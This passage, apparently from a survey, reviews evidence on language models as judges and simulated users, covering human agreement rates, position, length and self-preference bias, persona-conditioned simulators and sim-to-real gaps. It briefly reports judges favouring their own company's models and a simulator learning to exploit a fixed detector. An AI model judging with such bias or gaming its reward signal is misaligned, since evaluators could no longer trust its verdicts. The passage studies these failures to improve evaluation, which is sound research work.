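The rule-based judge has the strongest result. It agreed with people on 86.7% of comparisons in the first sample, while people agreed with each other on 88.9%. In the larger second sample, which had 20 replies for each of nine rules, agreement varied by rule. On whether a reply invented personal details, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 97.5% of the time, slightly more than they agreed with each other. On flattery, it agreed with them only 70% of the time, while people agreed with each other 90% of the time. Judging whether praise is excessive requires a sense of how much the user's message deserved, which the written rule can't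 fully supply.

These results also come from a favourable setting. The annotators came from the research group, and the researchers had revised the rules until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading. GPT-5.4 received the same rules, which had not been tuned to its verdicts, and reached a kappa of only 0.44 in the second sample. The tuning may account for part of the difference, so a developer who switches to another judge should validate the new one, even if the prompt stays the same.

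The counselling study's 88% is the highest percentage in the table, but it represents only 44 matches out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. The target was a majority vote, which is easier to match than one expert. The pairs were probably easy as well, because GPT-4o had rated several possible replies each time and the researchers paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest.

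The experts agreed with each other only modestly, scoring 0.415 on Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected statistic. Adding GPT-4o as a fourth rater raised the score to 0.438, a change well within the margin of error. GPT-4o seems to have agreed with the experts on clear cases, but the study doesn't show how well it would agree with them on close ones.

Mukherjee and colleagues also arrive at 88%, but theirs is a ratio of two correlations. On task quality, which depends on requirements a rater can check, the correlation between model and human ratings was 88% of the correlation between human raters (0.418 divided by 0.474). With the same answers and human raters, the same model judges reached only 66% of the human–human level on hallucinations and 58% on linguistic acceptability.

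Mukherjee and colleagues classify both of the weaker criteria as subjective. That seems right for whether a sentence sounds natural, but less so for hallucinations, because whether a claim is false doesn't depend on the rater's taste. Models may know less about daily life in these communities than the raters do. If so, a better-informed judge could close part of the gap.

### Why agreement among models proves little

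A developer without human labels can ask several models and trust the answer they agree on if the models make unrelated mistakes. For example, if two equally accurate models with unrelated errors agree on 90% of two-way choices, each must be right about 95% of the time, assuming they do better than chance. But if both always choose the longer answer, they will agree every time, whether or not that answer is better.

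Models can make the same mistakes for many reasons. Mukherjee and colleagues point to overlapping training text and similar post-training methods, and their results fit this explanation. On linguistic acceptability, two models agreed with each other about as much as two people did (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but a model and a person agreed less (0.207), so the models' consensus differed from the human one.

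The gap was wider when models compared pairs of answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The average kappa was 0.445 between models and 0.128 between models and people. Models probably have less training data in these languages, so the gap may be smaller in English.

A bigger panel of judges doesn't solve the problem, because a majority vote cancels out mistakes that only one or two judges make but leaves those they all share. Mukherjee and colleagues found that combining judges brought the result closer to the models' common pattern rather than people's.

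A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found that two small open models gave the same score three times in a row for over 92% of answers, but their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34. The study is small, but we would expect a judge with a fixed bias to behave this way.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why model judges agree or disagree with each other. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and level of detail. On average, two judges chose the same overall winner 74.0% of the time. Judges matched the datasets' own labels less often, 66.5% of the time on average, though some of those labels came from AI or benchmark rules instead of people.

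Across the dataset, judges who chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities. They seemed to notice the same things but weigh them differently. For one pair of home-workout plans, 8 judges preferred the first and 11 preferred the second. All 19 thought the second was more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer thought the first was more insightful.

If judges and people also differ mainly in their weights, a modest number of human labels could correct much of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues left each judge's views on the 87 qualities unchanged and learned new weights from the datasets' labels. Average agreement with labels set aside for testing rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. In tests on four of the judges, 256 labels from each dataset were enough to raise agreement by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points.

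Changing how much each quality counts can't correct a judge's mistake about the quality itself. Judges who chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate. When they disagree about accuracy, some of them must be wrong, and changing how much accuracy counts won't show which.

### Position, length and self-preference

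Three biases come up repeatedly in work on model judges, and each needs a different test.

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, researchers show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. If a judge picks the same answer both times for 78 of 100 pairs, whichever answer comes first for 18, and whichever comes second for 4, its verdict depends on the order for 22% of pairs. If these reversals were random noise, the judge would favour each position about equally often, so the 18 to 4 split suggests a real preference for the first position.

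Position bias varies a lot between judges. Cao and colleagues asked about every quality in both orders and excluded two of their 21 judges from one analysis for severe bias. Among pairs of judges that had chosen different winners, including those two lowered average agreement on individual qualities only from 85.9% to 83.6%, so a judge too biased to use can go unnoticed in an average over many judges.

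Shuffling the order of the two answers, as AlpacaFarm did, prevents either from having a systematic advantage but leaves random errors in the labels. Averaging over both orders, as in Google's RLAIF experiments, reduces those errors but takes twice as many calls to the judge.

*Length bias* is harder to define, because a longer answer is sometimes better, and a judge that often picks the longer one isn't necessarily biased. For a judge meant to imitate people, a useful measure is how much more often it picks the longer answer than people do on the same pairs. By that measure, the bias of AlpacaFarm's simulated raters was only two percentage points. For a judge meant to teach a model, a better test is to pad an answer with repetition and see whether the verdict changes.

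No single estimate of length bias will hold for every dataset. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred answer tended to be longer in one dataset and shorter in another. A judge that consistently favors long answers would appear well aligned with the first set of labels and biased on the second.

*Self-preference* is a judge model's tendency to favour its own text or text from other models by the same company. High scores for that text don't prove self-preference, since the text may be better. To tell the difference, researchers need ratings of the same answers from people, or at least from judges made by other companies.

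Huang and colleagues took the second approach because Anthropic made both their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and some of the models it was assessing. They had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the same replies. Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient than GPT-5.4 towards every model. It found violations in 28.5% of checks on Claude Opus 5.5, compared with GPT-5.4's 41.2%, and in 27.6% of checks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with GPT-5.4's 34.7%. Only the extra leniency towards Anthropic's models could be self-preference.

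That extra leniency averaged 5.6 percentage points relative to GPT-5.4 and 4.3 relative to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of it was not specific to Anthropic, because the judges differed in a similar way on other companies' models with few violations. After adjusting for this, the Claude Opus models still showed a gap of about four points in the comparison with GPT-5.4. Part of that gap may come from GPT-5.4 favouring OpenAI's models.

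All three judges put the same two models at the top of the ranking and the same one at the bottom, so self-preference of this size did not change the main result. It could matter more when a judge chooses between two close answers, because a small preference can then change the label. The estimate also comes from judgments based on written rules about specific behaviour, which leave less room for taste than a general question about which answer is better.

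## Matching a population and matching a person

A judge that predicts the population well can still be poor at predicting what one particular person would prefer.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a simulator picks A at random 60% of the time, whoever it is meant to imitate. Over many people, its total will be right. But it matches the people who prefer A only 60% of the time and the people who prefer B only 40% of the time, so its agreement with individuals is

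$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

That is barely better than tossing a coin. A simulator that always picked A would agree with 60% of individuals, but it would wrongly predict that everybody prefers A. To match both the population and individuals well, a simulator needs some information about which people prefer B.

*Persona conditioning* is the usual way to provide that information. The prompt describes a person, for example by age, country and values, and instructs the model to answer as that person would.

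### 530 people and their simulated counterparts

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested persona conditioning by running the same experiment on real people and on simulated versions of them. The people had contributed conversations and ratings to the PRISM dataset in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four assistants without knowing which was which.

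All four assistants were Llama models from Meta. One was the ordinary 8-billion-parameter version, and another was the same model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings. A third also learned a short numerical code for each participant from that person's own ratings. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the participant in its prompt.

Each participant did four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they sent the same opening message to all four assistants, continued the conversations side by side for at least two minutes, and then ranked the assistants. On average, people ranked the personally trained assistant first, followed by the one trained on pooled ratings, the ordinary model and the one with the description in its prompt. The gap between the top two was not significant.

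GPT-4o then played each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, their account of their values and a few sentences they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. In one condition, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and ranked the assistants. In the other, it received only the instructions for the round, held its own conversations with the four assistants and then ranked them.

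| Comparison with people | GPT-4o judging the person's conversations | GPT-4o holding new conversations | The person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the four assistants' overall scores | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Rank correlation with the individual | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Same top choice as the individual | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

The overall score is the estimated probability that an assistant ranks first. A high correlation is easy to get with only four assistants, but the scores were also close to the human ones, with a typical error of about one percentage point. The ranking from the new conversations matched the full human ranking. The ranking from judging the real conversations swapped the top two assistants, which people could hardly tell apart.

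The predictions for individuals were much worse. A ranking of four assistants orders six pairs, and the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.22 means that GPT-4o and the person agreed on about 61% of pairs, and 0.11 means they agreed on just over 55%. Random rankings would agree on half of the pairs and a quarter of the top choices.

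A harder baseline to beat than random guessing is to ignore the profiles and predict the same ranking for everybody. The win rates that Kirk and colleagues estimate from the human rankings imply that the average human order would have a rank correlation of about 0.18 with individuals' rankings and would name the right favourite about 31% of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, its correlation was lower than that, and it named the right favourite roughly as often. Yet its rankings, pooled across all the simulated people, gave exactly the average human order. A researcher would therefore have predicted individuals' rankings better by using the pooled order for everyone than by using each person's own simulation.

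GPT-4o did better than the average order when it read the person's conversations, especially at naming the favourite. The profile may have helped, but some conversations go better than others, and a judge who knew nothing about the person might notice that too. Every simulated judge in the experiment had a profile, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

The human figures in the last column are an imperfect ceiling. After ranking the assistants, participants also rated each one from 0 to 100, and Kirk and colleagues turned these ratings into a second ranking. Comparing the two rankings measures how consistently people answer two questions within a few minutes, and they might be less consistent after a month. The comparison is also too strict for the simulated people who held new conversations, since a real person who talked to the four assistants again might rank them differently.

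Outdated profiles probably don't explain the poor predictions, because 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 statement still reflected their preferences. The choice of topic wasn't the main problem either. When GPT-4o started from the person's real opening message in another condition, it still picked the right favourite only about 32% of the time.

### How errors about individuals disappear from the totals

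When GPT-4o held new conversations, it ranked the assistant listed first in its prompt as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last only 7.2% of the time, despite instructions not to let the order affect its ranking. The bias was weaker but still large when it judged the real conversations, where it ranked the first assistant best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. People chose the assistant in the first position 24.1% of the time and the one in the last position 28.6%.

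Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order in every trial, so the bias largely cancelled out in the totals over the 1,855 trials compared, but it could still decide any single ranking. A participant's favourite came last in GPT-4o's prompt about a quarter of the time, while GPT-4o chose the last assistant in only 7.2% of trials. Even if all of those choices had been correct, GPT-4o could have matched fewer than three in ten of the favourites listed last.

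A bias that people share can also make the totals look right. Each additional 100 characters from an assistant raised the odds of a top ranking by about 15% among people, and by a similar amount among the simulated participants. Opening answers averaged 262 characters from the assistant with the description in its prompt, 306 from the ordinary model and 355 from the two trained on PRISM. Sorting the assistants by length would therefore reproduce almost the whole human ranking without any knowledge of the participants. People also rewarded other things, and the personally trained assistant kept a small advantage after adjustment for length. But good totals in this experiment are weak evidence that GPT-4o understood what any participant wanted.

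People and simulated participants also rewarded some of the same qualities, such as specific answers and flattery. But assistants that behaved like a friend did slightly better only with people, not with the simulated participants who held their own conversations.

### Simulated people are too much alike

The new conversations also test how GPT-4o, as a simulated user, chooses what to talk about. It tended to choose broad policy debates that never go out of date, such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only real people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. They also discussed events that happened after GPT-4o's training data ended. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's training and safety restrictions, which shaped its choice of topics more than the profiles did.

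To measure variety, the researchers converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how far apart different people's messages were. In all four kinds of round, simulated people's messages were much closer together than real people's, and the two sets of distances barely overlapped. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where real people's conversations varied most. Generating more simulated people would therefore add fewer new situations than the number of profiles suggests.

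The simulated participants also wrote differently from real people. GPT-5.4 graded messages from both groups from 1 to 10 on several traits. Real people scored 7.28 for naturalness and GPT-4o scored 2.27, although its prompt had asked for a casual tone and no more than 50 words. GPT-4o scored 3.62 for repeating details from its profile, compared with 1.36 for people. It also praised and agreed with the assistants far more than people did, 90% of whom received the lowest possible score on that measure. These grades come from another model, but the gaps are too wide to depend on its exact standard.

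A simulated user's manner also changes how the assistant behaves. The same four assistants were more opinionated, more specific and somewhat more sycophantic with GPT-4o as the user than with people, so the simulated participants were ranking behaviour that the real participants had not seen.

Flattery also developed differently over a conversation when the user was simulated. With real people, a more flattering message from either side predicted more flattery from the other side in the next turn, but with GPT-4o as the user, a more flattering user message predicted a less flattering reply. A developer who used simulated users to look for escalating flattery could easily miss it.

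### More information about each person

Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a common but fairly simple method, putting a profile in GPT-4o's prompt, rather than the best newer simulators can do. A stronger model might make better use of the same profile, but a longer description may not help. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 on people's preferences about designs. It found that detailed personas, which included real participants' demographics, personality and other information, gave remarkably similar results to personas with no features.

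A persona can even introduce errors. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulated users of recommendation systems whose profiles describe how active they are. Users with a high activity level kept browsing and consumed items that didn't suit their taste. The simulation logs then became positive preference labels for training a recommender, so the activity trait changed the record of what these users like. The paper's remedy is to make a simulated user's decision to stop browsing depend on how well the items match that user's taste.

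A record of a person's past choices is the most direct information about their preferences. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who compared answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and could call a comparison neutral. For each task, the researchers gave a model examples drawn from 40 of an annotator's judgements and tested whether it could predict the other 60. Some examples also included the annotator's spoken explanation of the choice, or a log of what they had clicked and read.

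The setup that He and colleagues recommend gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, eight of an annotator's judgements with explanations. The model then correctly predicted 58.1% of verdicts on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% without examples and 33% for guessing among the three verdicts. The explanations helped most, although they took about five times as long to collect as the logs. Adding the logs usually made the predictions worse.

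Part of the improvement came from using the annotator's own examples. Averaged over all the settings, these gave results 2.8 percentage points better on harmlessness and 4.4 points better on helpfulness than examples from somebody else. But the method did not significantly beat a rule that always predicted each annotator's most common verdict. For an annotator who calls half of all comparisons neutral, that rule is right half of the time. It would be useless for labelling data, because it ignores the answers, but it shows that little of the method's accuracy need come from understanding a person's taste.

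The annotator disagreed with the majority verdict on between a fifth and a quarter of the items. He and colleagues treat these items as the decisive test, because predicting the majority verdict would always be wrong on them. Their method predicted the annotator's verdict on 36.7% of such items for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so this result is less impressive than the comparison with the majority verdict suggests. The annotators who disagreed with the majority most often were also the hardest to predict.

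Some people may be inconsistent, and He and colleagues didn't ask the annotators to judge the same items again later, so nobody knows how close 58% is to the best achievable score. The models in the study are also old by current standards. Still, real past choices with reasons attached improved the predictions by only six to ten points, which suggests that a short profile leaves out a lot.

Other simulators learn from personal data through training instead of from examples in a prompt. *Mirroring Users* (2025) fine-tuned models on feedback from users of recommendation systems, and in most cases these models predicted real behaviour better than the leading proprietary models of the time. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a model infers a persona from a person's writing, including their recurring preferences and irritations, usual reply length, punctuation habits and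 relevant experiences. This approach addresses the polished, uniform style that distinguished GPT-4o from real users in *PRISM-X*, but a simulator can write like a person without matching their preferences.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of decision being predicted. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 predicted people's choices in a survey about home heating with an average accuracy of 77%, but the researchers considered the results insufficient for practical use. A survey choice with a few stated attributes, such as price, should be easier to predict than a choice between two open-ended answers that differ in dozens of ways. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites a broader comparison of 45 models in which even the strong ones did not reliably simulate human groups.

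### Population estimates can also fail

Simulators don't always get populations right, even though the overall scores in *PRISM-X* were accurate. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six models with real survey results on 60 questions in 12 countries. Each model answered repeatedly as a randomly chosen person from a given country, to estimate what share of the population would choose each option. The average of the six models was wrong by about 20 percentage points.

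Zerhoudi attributes 58% of the variation in the models' errors to mistakes that all six models shared, and about two-thirds of that shared part was the same in every country. If the models overstate support for a policy by 20 points in both Japan and Kenya, for example, the estimated difference between the two countries will still be right. The errors in *PRISM-X* cancelled in a similar way, because GPT-4o's position bias favoured every assistant equally.

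The estimated differences between countries were therefore somewhat more accurate, but they were still off by almost 17 points on average. Zerhoudi tested whether each estimated difference was within ten points of the real one. The evidence showed that 20% were and 32% were not, but was too uncertain to settle the other 48%. A simulator that correctly ranks four assistants might still be badly wrong about how two groups of people differ.

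A modest amount of human data can correct the part of the error that is the same across countries. Zerhoudi used real answers from seven countries to calculate how far off the models were on each question, then subtracted that amount from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. This method can't remove an error specific to one country, and it wouldn't remove one specific to a minority whose answers weren't used to calculate the correction.

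### Labels for minorities and for personal taste

How much individual accuracy matters depends on what the labels are for. Simulated people who are individually unreliable may still show which of several assistants people like best on average, as long as their errors cancel out. *PRISM-X* supports that use, at least for four assistants and with the order shuffled.

To train a single reward model, a simulator has to match the split of opinion on each request, not just the average across requests. Suppose 90% of people prefer A's answer to one request and 30% prefer A's answer to another. A simulator that gives 60% both times gets A's average right, but it trains the reward model to favor A's second answer, when most people preferred the alternative. The training doesn't depend on which person gave which label, so mistakes about individuals do no harm if they leave the split on each request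 unchanged.

For a minority, even the right split on a single request can conceal a serious error. Suppose 80% of the raters belong to a majority group in which 70% prefer answer A, and the other 20% belong to a minority in which only 20% do. Overall, 60% prefer A:

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60$$

A simulator that gives A a 60% chance for every persona reproduces this total exactly, but it also predicts that most of the minority prefer A, when four in five of them prefer B. Anyone who used these labels to check how well a model serves the minority would draw the wrong conclusion. To catch the error, a developer has to compare the simulated labels with labels from enough real raters in that group.

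Labels meant to capture personal taste have to match individuals. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) uses models with reader profiles to choose between explanations of a fact-check, then trains a system on these choices to rewrite explanations for different readers. This avoids collecting human preferences on a large scale. But if the simulated choices match the population and are unrelated to what each reader wants, as in the 60% example at the start, they contain no information about personal taste. A system trained on them could learn what readers like on average, or differences between profiles that exist only in the simulator.

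Personalised training may have less to gain than this suggests. In *PRISM-X*, people rated an assistant trained on their own real ratings only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than one trained on everybody's ratings. For many users, a model trained on a varied group of people may be nearly as good as a personal one. Kirk and colleagues caution that participants who returned with the same interests and style as in 2023 may already have been well served by the pooled data. The small average difference could also hide a larger one for people with unusual tastes, for whom a personalised model should matter most. In experiments by He and colleagues, a simulator's predictions were worst for these people.

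## Simulated users judged by the assistants they train

A simulated user can help train an assistant without predicting anyone's preferences, because a separate judge can score the assistant's replies. The simulated user's messages still have to be realistic, but researchers mean different things by "realistic".

A simulator can do well on one of three criteria and badly on another. It may write like a person, with the same short messages, typos and missing context. It may react like a person, losing patience or objecting where people would. Or it may be useful for training, meaning that people prefer the assistant trained with it.

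Simulated users can be trained to write like real people. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw pairs of dialogues, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick out the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when the simulator was a general-purpose model, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was TRACER-7B, a small model trained to simulate users. A simulator could pass this test and still accept a bad answer that would have annoyed a real person. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) therefore measures reactions separately, by checking whether simulated users criticise the assistant at the same moments as the real users in 4,000 conversations.

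### Changing only the simulated user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues evaluated user simulators by the assistants trained with them. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one assistant, changing only the simulated user, and asked people which copy they preferred.

The assistant was a small, older open model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and the simulated users ran on a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. Before each conversation, the simulator received a short summary of what a real user wanted, such as converting a website to a PDF. The assistant had to work this out from the messages. After at most five exchanges, two other models scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on how well the assistant served the user's goal, and the average score was the reward. Each assistant was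 trained on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

The basic simulated user was prompted to act like a person, to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. It wrote every user message, including the first. The main alternative was a simulator fine-tuned on about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real people's exchanges with OpenAI's models. It learned to predict what the user would type next and when the user would leave.

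In the human test, 283 people each received a randomly assigned type of writing task, such as a blog post or a personal statement, and picked a topic from a list. They talked to two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply.

The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained version (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), counting ties as half a win, so people showed no clear preference for it. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained version and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-player, both statistically significant.

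The role-player had seemed to work very well, since the model judges' average score when the assistant talked to it rose from 68.5 out of 100 before training to 88.5 afterwards. Bad judges can't fully explain why the assistant didn't improve with people, because the same judges rewarded the assistant that people did prefer.

Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as natural and attentive to context, though some found its answers too long or too literary. They found the other trained assistant thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points. The reported win rates are not adjusted for length, so longer answers may account for some of the preference.

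The human test also changed both the simulator and the source of the opening messages. The fine-tuned simulator opened every conversation with a real user's first message, while the role-player made up its own. Some of the advantage could come from practising on real requests, regardless of which simulator wrote the follow-ups.

### Real openings, personas and bigger simulators

Suh and colleagues separated these effects on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations from WildChat users. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and three models not used in the training check it against about 11 requirements specific to that conversation. The comparison includes two improved role-players that start from a real opening message. One also receives a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user, a careless typist or somebody who keeps asking side questions.

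The last two columns of the table show the model judges' scores, out of 100, for each assistant's conversations with the simulator used in its training and with a simulator not used to train any of the assistants. The second simulator was trained on later WildChat conversations with different assistants.

| Simulated user in training | WildBench requirements met | WildBench win rate over the untrained assistant | Score with its training partner | Score with an unseen simulator |
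|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | – | – | 61.1 |
| Role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-player, real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% | 86.8 | 74.7 |
| Role-player, real opening and persona | 57.7% | 61.3% | 83.8 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 82.5 | 82.8 |

Real opening messages raised the share of requirements met by 3.0 points, almost two-fifths of the 7.9-point gap between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. In the fairest test of fine-tuning itself, both simulators had the same opening messages and no personas. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60.0% of comparisons against the assistant trained with the other simulator.

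The evidence that personas help is much weaker. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, though Suh and colleagues describe personas as a further improvement. When they repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the simulators ranked in the same order, and the difference personas made was again within the margin of error.

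Increasing model size helped the fine-tuned simulator more than the role-player. The assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter version 56.8% of the time. Suh and colleagues report no significant gain for role-players, but their table shows a 53.3% win rate for the same increase in the newer Qwen3 family, just outside the margin of error of 2.7 points. Still, the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-player 57.4% of the time. Larger role-players may help less because a more capable model probably writes better prose than real users typically do.

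Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It received the first part of a real WildChat conversation, wrote the next reply, and was scored on that reply alone. On WildBench, this assistant beat all three assistants trained with role-players, winning 57% to 63% of the time, and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

WildBench favours this simpler method because it also tests a single reply to a fixed conversation. In live conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. But the human test didn't include the assistant trained without a simulated user. A developer who already has real conversations therefore has good reason to avoid a basic role-player, but only modest evidence, all from model judges, that a fine-tuned simulator is worth the extra computing.

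### What a predictable partner leaves out

Suh and colleagues attribute the role-player's failure to its predictability. In reinforcement learning, the user's next message determines what the assistant has to deal with next, so a role-player that nearly always replies clearly and helpfully keeps putting the assistant in the same few situations. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant that has never practised on such messages can't be expected to handle them well.

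The cross-simulator scores fit this account. When the basic role-player played the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. With the unseen simulator as the user, they scored 73.0 and 82.8. Another test used the assistant trained with real openings and no persona. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, this assistant fell further behind as the conversation went on. The gap stayed about the same when the user was the simulator it had trained with.

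The table also shows that a matched test, in which an assistant is tested with the simulator that trained it, can be misleading. The assistants' ranking on matched tests is the exact reverse of their ranking on WildBench. Cooperative simulators are easier to please, so a high score partly reflects how undemanding the simulated user was. Suh and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually relied on matched tests.

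They suggest testing with an unfamiliar simulator as a cheap substitute for a human study. The unfamiliar simulator ranked the two trained assistants in the same order as people did. But it scored the assistant trained with the basic role-player 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people saw no improvement. The tasks differed, since people did only writing tasks, but a developer who relied on that score would have expected a clear success.

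No experiment changed predictability while keeping everything else fixed, so it isn't proven to be the cause either. The personas were meant to make the role-player more varied, but they hardly helped. Perhaps the variety has to resemble that of real users, which four or five character sketches can't supply.

Suh and colleagues compared simulated and real messages on nine measures, only some of which helped predict which simulator would train the best assistant. Ranking the simulators by similarity to real users in meaning, message length and when they ended the conversation broadly matched the ranking of the trained assistants, but ranking them by word length or capitalisation did not. The role-players almost never ended a conversation, so the assistants trained with them got little training on users who give up.

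A simulator fine-tuned on real messages can become unrealistic too. It learned how people respond to the assistants in WildChat, but the new assistant's replies look less and less like those assistants' replies as training changes it. The simulator also sometimes repeated its previous message, and the researchers then had it generate another. They propose starting the simulator later in a real conversation, so that it has to continue for only a few turns, or occasionally collecting new conversations with people.

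*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found a related problem in training the simulator. It rewards a simulator when a second model, the detector, mistakes its conversations for real ones. If the detector stays fixed, the simulator can learn to exploit the detector's weaknesses, and its conversations become easier to distinguish from real ones. Retraining the detector during the simulator's training prevented this.

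### Customers who are too easy to serve

Undemanding users also make finished systems look better than they are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured this effect in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop, normally with a language model as the customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, so any difference in results came from the customers.

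The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and as many as 77.8% with simulated ones. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

Part of the reason is that simulated customers volunteer more information. A person might ask for help with a return and mention a first name, while a simulator is more likely to supply a full name, email address, order number and date in one message, so the agent never has to ask. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while GPT-4o more often tried a different approach. GPT-4o was similarly agreeable as a simulated participant in *PRISM-X*.

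The human customers were also playing roles, with a written scenario and no money at stake, so real customers may be even harder to deal with. The success rates are also a narrow measure, because τ-bench counts a task as completed if the final database matches the expected one. The human customers often disagreed with these results. They considered 71% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful.

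Fine-tuned simulators did badly in this setting. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task results and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8B, whose recipe Suh and colleagues followed, scored 62.0 and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

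This result doesn't necessarily contradict the success of fine-tuning in the experiments by Suh and colleagues, because the tasks are very different. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about what to ask for and what to accept, whereas a model fine-tuned on WildChat has learned to continue casual conversations from a one-line goal. The agent succeeded less often with the specialised simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following the instructions. Suh and colleagues had expected their own simulator to struggle on τ-bench for similar reasons. Training on real messages probably helps most with conversations like those in the training data.

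Better prompts are a simpler remedy, but the results so far are discouraging. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on what they had learned about human customers. Some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates matched those with human customers less closely.

*AutoSim* (2026) found the same limit with simulated users of a search assistant. The simulated users' messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users. Telling the model to be terse, repeatedly revising the prompt and adding examples of real messages changed surface statistics such as length, but a trained classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones. The same system's judgements of which passages were relevant already agreed with those of human assessors. The model was therefore a decent simulated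 rater but a poor simulated user on the same task, so the two roles need to be checked separately.

### Describing the user in more detail

A detailed user profile can make simulated conversations more useful for comparing assistants, at least when the profile comes from a real conversation. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine assistants on a maths problem or a document and then rated the assistant. They then had GPT-4o play the users and rate the assistants in the simulated conversations. They grouped the ratings by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type, giving 27 groups for each task, and measured how closely the simulated ratings matched the human ones.

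With a plain prompt and step-by-step reasoning, the rank correlation was 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for documents. The best profiles raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. A profile could include what the person knew, what they wanted from the document, and more than 25 style traits, such as how they gave feedback or asked for clarification.

Copying how people write made little difference on its own. In maths tutoring, the most useful information was about how a person interacted, including the length of their messages. GPT-4o's messages averaged 90 words without a profile and 24 with the best profile, while people's averaged 16. A tutor has to do more to find out what a student has understood when the student replies in a few words instead of explaining their reasoning in a paragraph. The full profile helped in document writing, because writers have preferences that the assistant can't guess.

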